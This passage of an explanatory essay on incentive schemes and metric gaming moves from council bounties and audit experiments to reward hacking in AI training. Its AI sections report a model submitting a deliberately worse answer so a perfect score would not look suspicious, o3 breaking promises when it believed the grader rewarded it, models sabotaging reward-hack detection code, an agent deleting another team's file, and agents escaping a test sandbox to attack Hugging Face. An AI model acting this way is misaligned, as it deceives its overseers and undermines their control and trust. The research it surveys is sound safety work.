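Here b is the bonus, V(b) is the council's expected yearly gain from the relationship, and r is now the interest rate. Dividing V(b) by r gives the present value of the gains in all later years.

For example, suppose a good year is worth £100 more to the council than a bad one, and the work in a bad year is worth just what the catcher could earn elsewhere. If the catcher values the effort needed for a probability a of a good year at £100a², a bonus of £b will lead the catcher to choose a = b/200, and V(b) = b/2 − b²/400. The best bonus is £100, which gives the council £25 a year. The council can credibly promise this bonus at any interest rate up to 25%. At 40% the largest credible bonus is £40, and at 50% no bonus is credible.

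Such rates are less extreme than they look, because r also includes the chance that the relationship will end. If ordinary interest is 5% and the job has a one-in-four chance of disappearing each year, r is 40%.

A promise can also lose credibility when circumstances change. IBM told its employees for decades that it would not lay anyone off, then abandoned the policy after smaller computers reduced demand for its mainframes. At the investment bank First Boston, many bankers left after a second year of bonuses they considered too low. The new owner, Credit Suisse, said performance had been low, while the bankers expected to earn what other banks paid. Gibbons acknowledges that this may have been an honest misunderstanding. The model rules out such disputes by assuming that both sides see the same result. Promises are harder to sustain when the two sides see different results.

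Firms can combine a formula with judgement. Lincoln Electric pays its workers piece rates, but about half of their pay is a bonus that depends on a supervisor's view of their cooperation, innovation and dependability. The bonus rewards what the piece rate doesn't measure, and it can be smaller than it would be without the piece rate, so the firm is less tempted to withhold it.

Some evidence suggests that such judgements contain real information. Gibbons cites a study by Hayes and Schaefer, which found that the part of chief executives' pay not explained by current performance measures predicted the firm's later performance. This does not show that discretionary pay made the executives work better. An agent can also try to please the judge instead of serving the goal, much as a water company might try to win favour with the officials who supervise it.

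### Give the tasks to different people

The school in the earlier example had to keep its reward for basic skills low so that teachers would not neglect reasoning. If one teacher covers only basic skills and another only reasoning, rewarding the first no longer takes time away from reasoning. The school can then pay the first teacher the full value of each hour spent on basic skills and give the second a salary.

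Chaigneau and co-author Nicolas Sahuguet note that Holmström recommends this kind of division. They also cite Prendergast's argument that it lets an organisation fill narrow jobs with people whose leanings suit them, such as by giving tax enforcement to officials inclined to be hard on taxpayers.

The teacher who is paid a bonus can still drill pupils for the test, and the school must still rely on the other teacher's own motives or a supervisor's judgement. Dividing the work can also make it hard to coordinate, which is why Ederer and colleagues assume that one agent must do both tasks.

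Some jobs consist of a single decision. Chaigneau and Sahuguet give the example of a manager who divides a budget between making profits and improving the firm's social and environmental record. Even if two people each spent one share of the budget, someone would still have to decide how large each share should be.

### Check the numbers independently

Since 1996, factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that could cause heavy pollution have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chooses and pays its own auditor, so a strict auditor risks losing clients. Under the rules, an auditor who filed false reports could lose certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000 rupees, while factories paid an average of about 24,000 for an audit, so some auditors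 were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state's pollution regulator. They chose about half of 473 plants at random for the new system. They randomly assigned auditors to these plants and paid them 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineering colleges that did not audit such plants repeated a random 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

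Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a plant met the pollution standard, and many of these were just below the limit. The new system reduced such false readings by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from using more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. The regulator usually reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so this pattern suggests that better information made those penalties more of a threat.

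Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as one package, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with repeat measurements. If nobody repeated the measurements, auditors could keep the higher fee and make up their readings as before. Some non-experimental evidence also suggests that paying for accuracy helped in the second year.

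Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so plants could run their cleaning equipment on the day of the visit. Two years may also be too short for plants to find other ways around the system, such as bribing the people who repeat the measurements. Checking works best when the metric is close to the goal, as pollution readings are. An honest count of dead rabbits, by contrast, would still include those bred for the reward.

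### Work out the gaming in advance

If the regulator knows how agents can game a metric, it can choose a scoring rule that rewards honest effort more than gaming. Kleinberg and Raghavan's main example is a teacher who sees pupils' test and homework marks but not how they earned them. Studying raises both marks, cheating on the test raises only the test mark, and looking up homework answers online raises only the homework mark. The table adds invented figures for what an hour of each is worth.

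| Use of one hour | Test marks | Homework marks | Grade if test counts 50% | Grade if test counts 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studying | 3 | 3 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cheating on the test | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Studying is the best use of an hour whenever the test counts for between 40% and 60% of the grade, even though a pupil graded on either mark alone would do better to cheat or copy. If the test counts for 70%, cheating is better.

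Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a rule exists unless the agent can get the same marks with less effort by switching from the intended effort to some unwanted mixture of activities. In the example, matching the marks from an hour of study takes 36 minutes of cheating and 36 minutes of copying, or 72 minutes in total, so a suitable rule exists. They also prove that if some rule that rewards higher marks can induce the intended effort, a weighted sum of the marks can too.

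If a new website doubles the marks from an hour of copying, 54 minutes of copying earns as many marks as an hour of study. No set of weights can then make studying worthwhile, so the teacher has to make copying harder or find another measure. The model assumes that pupils know the rule and respond to it perfectly. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this work to agents who may not fully understand the rule or how their actions affect their scores.

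To use such models, a regulator has to find out how easily people can game each measure. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) did this in a field experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. Some lenders there decide how much to lend people based on records of their phone use, and borrowers learn which habits raise their limit. The researchers built an app that recorded phone use in a similar way.

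In some weeks the researchers paid participants to change a single habit, chosen at random. Each extra cent per text led people to send about 25 more texts a week, while each extra cent per person called during working hours led them to call only about 0.5 more people. They then built a scoring rule that allowed for these differences. An ordinary machine-learning rule for guessing who had a high income deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, because richer people sent fewer. The new rule deducted only 0.107 cents and kept most of the weight on outgoing calls, which are harder to fake.

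Finally, they offered participants up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, if the app guessed that they had a high income or some other trait. Some participants saw the exact rule, while others did not. The table shows the typical error in the resulting payments, averaged over three traits.

| Scoring rule | Participants did not see the rule | Participants saw the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $4.00 | $4.93 |
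| Allows for gaming | $3.80 | $4.31 |

Revealing the ordinary rule raised its error by 23%. When participants could see the rule they faced, the new rule's error was 13% smaller than the ordinary rule's. It was only 8% larger than the ordinary rule's error when that rule was secret. Secrecy protected the ordinary rule while it lasted. People who had to guess how high earners use their phones often changed their habits in the wrong direction.

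The errors were large compared with the average payment of about $3, and phone use explained only about 2% of the variation in income even before anyone had a reason to game the rule. The experiment is therefore evidence that allowing for gaming reduces the damage, but not that phone records are a good way to judge income. The figures for participants who saw the rule also come from only 468 weekly observations.

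A regulator may not be able to run such an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics and online workers, to predict how participants would respond to payment. Their predictions made gaming look easier than it was, but the group ranked the habits fairly well, with a correlation of 0.75 between the predicted and actual difficulty of changing them. Habits can also become easier to change as people discover new tricks. To allow for this, the researchers used focus groups to find the easiest ways to change each habit, then discussed such methods with every participant.

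### Choose an agent with a useful bias

A firm can benefit from hiring managers who favour what it measures badly. Chaigneau and Sahuguet also work out how strong this bias should be.

In one model, a manager divides a fixed budget between two aims, such as profit and the environment. The manager knows more than the firm about where the money would do most good, so the firm uses rewards to get the manager to act on that knowledge. The firm rewards profit more strongly because it measures profit better, and this shifts the budget towards profit. A manager who favours the environment offsets that shift.

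If results and metrics all vary equally, the best manager's preferred share for profit is:

α = a* + (ρ2 − ρ1) / (3c + k)

Here a* is the share the firm would choose without knowing what the manager knows, and ρ1 and ρ2 are the correlations between metric and result for profit and the environment, respectively. c and k are the costs to the manager and the firm, respectively, of departing from their preferred shares. In the table, a* = 50%, ρ1 = 0.9, ρ2 = 0.1 and c = k = 1.

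| | Manager who shares the firm's preference | Best manager for the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Share for profit the manager prefers | 50% | 30% |
| Reward rate for profit | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Reward rate for the environment | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Average share that goes to profit | 63% | 50% |

The biased manager responds to the stronger reward for profit and, on average, divides the budget exactly as the firm wants. A manager who shares the firm's preference is better if the manager has no private knowledge, or if both metrics are either perfect or useless.

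The model could explain why firms that say they care about the environment often reward their executives only weakly for environmental performance. But it could also be that these firms do not mean what they say.

The firm also has to be able to tell which managers have the right bias. In a version of the model where firms compete for managers, those biased towards the badly measured aim can earn the most, which would give other applicants a reason to fake the bias. And the model assumes that rewards don't change the manager's preferences. If a strong reward for profit crowds out the manager's concern for the environment, the firm loses the bias it hired the manager for.

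### What the regulator still has to know

All these remedies require the regulator to know something about its goal or about how agents might game the metric. To choose a scoring rule that discourages rabbit breeding, the council has to know that catchers might breed rabbits and roughly how easy that is. To hire a catcher who cares about the wheat, it has to know that trampled wheat is a problem its metric misses.

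Straight-line pay needs no list of the gambles an agent might take, but it prevents only gambling and shifts in timing. Judgement can handle more kinds of surprises. A councillor who finds forty hutches behind a barn can refuse the bonus without having foreseen them. But someone has to look behind the barn and understand that the council wanted fewer rabbits in the fields, not more rabbits brought to the town hall.

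## Is training an AI system by reward the same thing?

Developers call training by reward *reinforcement learning*. A *grader*, either a program or another AI model, scores each of the system's attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. The rule that turns an attempt into a score is the *reward function*. A language model learning to write code might score 1 when its program passes a set of tests and 0 when it fails. Those tests are a metric, like the count of dead rabbits, and a program can pass them without doing what the developer wants. Developers call it *reward hacking* when an AI system games its reward or its tests in this way.

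A resident who earns a bounty gets money to spend, whereas a model's score goes to the training algorithm and may never be shown to the model.

Suppose a model honestly tries to solve coding problems in 99% of its attempts, and 60% of those attempts pass the tests. In the other 1% it takes a shortcut that always passes but solves nothing. If each round of training scales how often the model uses each method by that method's average score, the ratio of shortcuts to honest attempts grows by two-thirds every round. Shortcuts then make up 63% of attempts after ten rounds and 99.6% after twenty. If the model had never tried the shortcut, the shortcut's share would have stayed at zero.

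A resident who hears about a £6 bounty can work out that breeding rabbits pays before breeding any. The model in this example ends up gaming the tests without any such reasoning. It happened to take the shortcut once, and the algorithm made it more likely to do so again.

### A reward function as an incomplete contract

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares reward functions to contracts. A contract is *incomplete* if it does not specify what the parties should do in every possible situation. Human contracts are usually incomplete, and perhaps have to be, since nobody can foresee everything or describe all of it precisely enough for a court. A designer who writes a reward function has the same difficulty. The problem may be worse for reward functions, because they still assign a number in situations the designer overlooked, where a contract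 would specify nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a robot that earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase stands in the way and the reward function does not mention vases, the robot has no reason to avoid it. A person hired to carry boxes would walk around the vase, although the employment contract does not mention vases either. Courts read unwritten duties into contracts, employers and colleagues disapprove of carelessness, and most people know roughly what others expect. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call this the external structure that supports a contract. They propose building AI systems that can use this structure to fill gaps in a reward function, as people use it to fill gaps in a contract.

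Language models have since learned much about what people expect by training on human writing. This has not solved the problem, since a system can use its knowledge of what people would object to to avoid detection. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a 2026 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes a case that Anthropic reported about its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A human contractor might reason the same way, but would also risk losing a reputation, a job or a court case. A reward function includes no such penalties unless the developer adds them.

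### Does a trained system want its reward?

Economists can usually assume that a worker wants to be paid. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that a trained AI system does not necessarily want its reward. Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such a system would choose the reward over the pizza.

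Turner's argument is about policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that work roughly like the coding example above. They strengthen whatever processes inside the system led to a high score. If the system got a high score by looking for pizza, training makes it better at looking for pizza. The algorithm doesn't require the system to know what reward is.

If Turner is right, the formula G_AR = G_A0 + M_R can fail for a trained system, because the system may acquire a goal that is neither the developer's goal nor the metric. In one well-known experiment, researchers rewarded an agent in a video game for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, whether or not the coin was there. The reward was accurate in every training level, so the metric did not fail. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*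 (Brown and Young, 2026) studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks, tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and found that salient features of the environment drove what the agents did.

The fact that language models often cheat on tests does not refute Turner, because the shortcut in the coding example spread without the model wanting anything. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from *reward-seeking*, in which a model reasons about what would earn a high reward and acts on the answer. A boat in a racing game that goes round in circles collecting points is reward hacking, but it cannot be reward-seeking because it has no concept of a reward. A model that considers faking a test result, but decides against it because a grader would probably notice, is seeking reward without hacking it. It behaves as the developer wanted,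 but only as long as it expects a grader to notice faked results.

### Testing what a model responds to

A reward-seeking model is hard to tell from a well-intentioned one, because both behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate the two by changing what a model believes about its grader.

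They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, graders preferred one style of code and another authority, such as the user or the leadership of OpenAI, preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Neither copy read anything about preferences in the task itself. The researchers then compared how often each copy used a particular style, f:

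Grader gap = (rate of f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of f when the other authority prefers f)

If 70% of one copy's programs used the style and 30% of the other's did, the gap would be 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the other authority would have a negative gap. The comparison needs both copies because a single copy might use a style more often just from having read about it. The researchers trained the beliefs into the copies because a model may doubt an odd claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test.

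They applied the method to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 model, which had received no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap in favour of the grader tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. The gaps between other pairs of authorities changed comparatively little, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general.

In another evaluation, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its task only by using it. According to the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

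| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was less honest than the early one when it believed dishonesty would be rewarded, and more honest when it believed honesty would be. It behaved much more like the agent in an economics textbook. A developer who can check the results can steer such a system more easily, but the system is less reliable where nobody can check them.

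These results show that a policy-gradient method can produce a model whose actions depend heavily on what it predicts will earn reward, even when those actions go against the stated wishes of the company that built it. They do not refute Turner, whose definition of a reward optimizer is stricter. In this research, a model also counts as reward-seeking if it pursues the grader's approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding further modification.

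The finding may not apply to every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the pseudonymous researcher vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. This was a course project on a different model, so it does not show that the o3 result was wrong, but it is evidence that reinforcement learning does not always have this effect.

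Variety in training may explain some of the difference. *Physics of RL*, which analyzes a simplified mathematical model, suggests that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 attempts at one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task can be reinforced up to 10,000 times, and so can a general habit of working out what the grader will reward. If the developer spreads the same attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, the trick can be reinforced at most 100 times, while the general habit can still be reinforced 10,000 times. In the simplified model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win out even if it was very rare at the start.

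Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and co-authors from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures in training make a trait more common. It also predicts that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across many environments, including seeking reward. This creates a problem for developers, because varied training is a standard remedy for narrow habits like running to the right. Moving the coin between levels teaches an agent not to rely on direction, but adding more levels will never penalise an agent that correctly predicts what the grader will reward.

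### When the reward leaves something out

We can ask what would happen if a system maximised its reward function perfectly, even if training leads it to want something else. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who cares about several features of the world and a reward function that includes only some of them. More of any feature is better for the person, but the features compete for limited resources, so the system can keep raising some only by lowering others. They identify when unlimited optimisation of such a reward makes the person's situation arbitrarily bad.

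For example, suppose a council lets an AI system divide 100 hectares between crops and woodland, and rewards it only for crops. The council values x hectares of crops and y hectares of woodland at ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Hectares of crops | Hectares of woodland | Reward | Value to the council |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 6.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 6.8 |
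| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4.6 |
| 99.99 | 0.01 | 99.99 | 0.0 |

The system does some good at first, when crops are scarce. Past the halfway point it makes things worse, and as the last woodland disappears the value falls without limit.

The loss is unlimited because the logarithm treats having no woodland as infinitely bad. If the value were √x + √y instead, an even split would be worth 14.1 and only crops would be worth 10. The system would still go too far, but there would be a limit to the damage. The result also assumes that the system has enough power to leave no woodland. A weak system that stopped at 50 hectares would have done what the council wanted.

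Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two remedies. The reward can refer to the whole state of the world, for instance by penalising changes to anything the designer did not mention, or the person can update the reward as the system works. In the example, a council that looked at the land every few months could begin rewarding woodland once crops had reached 50 hectares. They therefore treat reward design as ongoing, much as parties to an incomplete contract renegotiate it. Updating the reward works only if the system changes the land slowly enough for someone to notice and does not resist the new reward.

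A reward function can also go wrong by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a reward that gives a little credit for reaching a state that is useful only as a step towards the real goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100, but the system then has to wait, so it can reach the goal only once every 50 steps. Repeatedly reaching the goal earns an average of 2 per step. If the designer also gives 5 per step for being in a position to reach the goal, the system earns more by staying in that position forever, and never reaches the goal. A designer could easily make this mistake, because people value things like money and preparation for what they lead to.

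### How rarely a proxy is safe

One could instead ask for a proxy that never increases when the true reward falls. Formally, a proxy reward is *hackable* if one possible behaviour scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. An unhackable proxy may still stay the same when the true reward increases.

Unhackable proxies are easy to find when a system has only a few possible behaviours. Suppose a resident can choose among three routines.

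| Weekly routine | Rabbits handed in (proxy) | Wild rabbits removed (true reward) |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Trap | 10 | 10 |
| Trap and breed | 15 | 10 |

The proxy is unhackable if the resident can only choose one of these routines, because no switch between them raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. It becomes hackable if the resident can also choose a routine at random each week. A resident who traps and breeds nine weeks out of ten, and does nothing in the tenth, hands in 13.5 rabbits a week on average and removes 9 wild ones. The proxy is then higher, and the true reward lower, than if the resident always trapped.

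More generally, if a system can follow any policy, including random ones, and both rewards are averages over what it does, then a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The two-task model, where the goal and the metric were arrows, f and g, shows why. Unless the arrows point in exactly the same direction, some change in behaviour raises the metric and lowers the goal. With f = (2, 0) and g = (2, 1), doing one unit less trapping and three units more breeding raises the metric by 1 and lowers the goal by 2.

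The theorem means only that a harmful change exists, not that training will find it. The 80p rabbit bounty was hackable in this sense and still gained most of what any scheme could. The theorem does rule out a proxy that is useful, imperfect and safe under any amount of optimisation. A developer who cannot write down the true reward therefore has to limit either the system's options or how far training optimises the proxy.

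### Measuring the point where more training hurts

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far one can push optimisation against a proxy reward. Developers then mostly trained chatbots with a *reward model*, a second AI model that had learned to predict which answers people would prefer. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model in their place. They trained smaller reward models on its judgements, optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

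The smaller model's score kept rising. The gold score rose, levelled off and then fell. When the researchers optimised by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed a simple curve:

Gold score = d(α − βd)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from the original model's (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence). α is the early benefit of optimisation, and β is how quickly that benefit runs out. For reinforcement learning, the curve was d(α − β ln d). The table uses the first curve with invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

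| Answers to choose from | Distance (d) | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |

In the trap-maker example, quality kept rising with the number of traps tried, because the errors were normal and independent of quality. Here, picking the best of 10,000 answers is worse than picking the best of ten. Quality peaked higher with larger reward models and with ones trained on more data. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point worked much like stopping early and did not improve results at a given distance from that point.

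The experiment used models that are small by current standards, and the gold model was only a stand-in for human judgement, but the same pattern has persisted. Much training now uses automatic checks, such as software tests, which avoid the errors of a learned reward model but have gaps of their own. Learned judges still fail too. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model at Anthropic to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation on its own. With both, the model learned to produce alarming findings or to state conclusions it had not established.

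They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one, which was harder to game. False alarms stayed rare only when the researchers included some models with nothing hidden. When these made up half of the training cases, a small investigating model scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model without this training.

### How often current systems cheat

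Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, gives the widest comparison of current models. It measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios for each of 20 models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using.

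| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the leading models is uncertain. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Since all these developers use reinforcement learning, the gap also shows that the method does not always lead to frequent cheating. Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Opus 5, which suggests that a developer can reduce cheating from one model to the next, though the tracker does not show how.

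The percentages depend on which scenarios Gray Swan chose, so they are not estimates of how often agents cheat in daily use. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. A model may still recognise that it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues put a grader's preference directly into a model's instructions, and in one transcript the model identified the preference as a trap and did the opposite.

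Counting cheats is also difficult. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of a task or does something the rules prohibit. AISI uses another AI model as a monitor to read everything the first one did. Because the monitor misses some cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) instead plants loopholes in the tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent used one. This gives reliable counts of how often agents use the planted loopholes, but not of how often they use loopholes the designers failed to notice.

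Cheating can also spread among agents without any further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents shared a record of their teammates' work. When they knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of the agents that saw that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. 34% cheated even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

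The agents also carried the habit over to new work. When they moved to a different problem and started with a blank record, 70% of those who had previously seen a cheat succeed went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those whose earlier record had also been blank. The models' parameters had not changed, so the cause must lie in what the agents had read. They may have taken an accepted cheat as information about what the reviewer wanted, just as parents in Haifa took the small fine as information about the owner.

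### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

Cawley (2026) is titled *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. If that claim is right, tests like Gray Swan's matter more. Gray Swan's figures cannot settle it, because they measure only how often each model cheats. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the question directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025).

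Researchers took a model that had not yet had safety training and gave it information about ways to cheat on coding tasks. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real tasks from Anthropic's training programme, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat on. As expected, it learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases.

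The economic models described earlier do not include this effect. In them, a resident who breeds rabbits for the bounty does not become more likely to steal. A likely explanation is that the language model had learned from human writing that cheating goes with other bad behaviour, so rewarding the cheating strengthened the rest. The researchers made cheating unusually likely by supplying the methods and picking vulnerable tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that rewarding cheating can lead to other bad behaviour, but not of how often this happens in ordinary training.

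Later evidence points in the same direction. Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to hack rewards. On a question of coding style unrelated to cheating, its gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. A second model, which had learned less thoroughly to cheat, changed far less. Anthropic reported that, during training, its Fable 5 model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward, and that this could affect what it did.

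The damage can extend beyond the test. Faisal describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

### Changes that reduced the problem

MacDiarmid and colleagues found three measures that worked. The most direct was to stop the model from cheating during training, by closing loopholes or penalising their use. Developers can do this only for loopholes they know about.

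Another remedy was to vary the safety training. Training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Safety training that covered a wider range of situations did better. Højmark and colleagues warn that such training could also teach a reward-seeking model which situations developers check.

In the third measure, *inoculation prompting*, the developer tells the model during training that taking shortcuts is acceptable in this task. The model still learns to cheat, and in the Anthropic experiments it did so more than 99% of the time, but other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The reward was the same with and without the instruction, so the difference came from what the rewarded act meant. Since the model had permission, cheating no longer meant breaking rules, and training on it did not strengthen a general tendency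 to break them.

Inoculation does not make the reward more accurate, and the model has still practised cheating. Højmark and colleagues describe inoculation as a partial remedy and cite later work in which models trained this way still generalised badly.

Giving an agent instructions after training takes less work, but the developer has to anticipate the problem. Efroni's benchmark compares prompts that tell an agent different amounts about a loophole, including prompts that do not mention the one it will encounter. Developers would need this last kind to work, because they could usually fix a known loophole with a better test. Vaid's results suggest that teams of agents also need rejected cheats removed from their shared record, not just labelled as rejected, since most agents who saw the label copied the cheat anyway.

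## Can AI agents be steered by contracts and payments?

A developer can pay an AI system for results instead of retraining it, as the council pays the residents for rabbits. This can work only if the payment matters to the system. Researchers who compute contracts for learning agents ensure this by building agents whose score includes pay. Others propose deals with *misaligned* systems, whose goals differ from the ones their developers intended, so they have to ask what such a system would accept.

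### Contracts for an agent that plans ahead

An agent that works on a task for several days may turn down a payment today because accepting it would reduce what it can earn tomorrow. The usual model of such a task is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each next state. In the principal-agent version, the regulator first announces a payment for each possible next state. The agent then chooses its action, and the regulator pays the amount set for the state that follows.

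Suppose a robot has two days to clear a field of rabbits, and its program maximises its pay minus what it spends on electricity. A day's work uses £3 of electricity and gives an 80% chance that the field is clear by evening. If the robot stays idle, the chance is 20%. Once the field is clear, it stays clear, and the robot can earn nothing more from it. The council cannot fine the robot for failing.

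The council can find the cheapest contract by starting with the last day. If it pays £b for a clear field, the robot earns an average of £(0.8b − 3) by working and £0.2b by staying idle, so it will work only if b is at least 5. At £5 it makes an average profit of £1 on the second day, but only if the field still has rabbits in it. Clearing the field on the first day gives up that £1, so the robot needs at least £6 to work that day. If the council offered £5 on both days, the robot would stay idle on the first.

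In general, the agent values an action a in state s at:

Q(s, a) = −c(s, a) + Σ μ(s′ | s, a) × [b(s, s′) + V(s′)]

Here c is the cost of the action, μ is the probability of each next state s′, b is the payment for reaching it, and V is what the agent expects to earn from then on. The sum runs over all possible next states. At each step, the regulator looks for the cheapest payments that make the action it wants at least as valuable to the agent as any other.

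This calculation requires a full list of states and probabilities. In 2024, Ivanov and colleagues proposed a method that learns the contract instead. According to *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (Helou, 2026), the method alternates between improving the agent's plan and improving the regulator's payments until neither side could gain by changing its own plan from any state onwards. Deep reinforcement learning lets the method handle large problems, and extensions to several agents have used payments to reduce conflicts between individual and group interests.

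In Helou's own model, the regulator and the agent can both start without knowing the environment. At each step the agent receives its own reward plus the regulator's transfer, so the formula G_A0 + M_R holds by construction. The regulator first learns how large a transfer it takes to change the agent's choices, then uses what it has learned. If the agent learns well enough, the average shortfall from the best possible total welfare shrinks towards zero.

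In *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) automate more of the regulator's job by training one neural network to design incentives for many different games. A second network computes how the players would respond. None of this work tests whether an existing AI system cares about being paid, because the researchers define the agent as caring about payment.

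### When the agent is wrong about the world

The robot's program may misjudge its chances. Suppose that on the second day it puts the chance of success from a day's work at 50% instead of 80%. The council now has to offer £10 for a clear field, and pays £8 on average instead of £4. Overconfidence lowers the payment. A robot that believes work always succeeds and idleness never does will work for an offer of £3 for a clear field. It expects to break even, but the council pays it only £2.40 on average.

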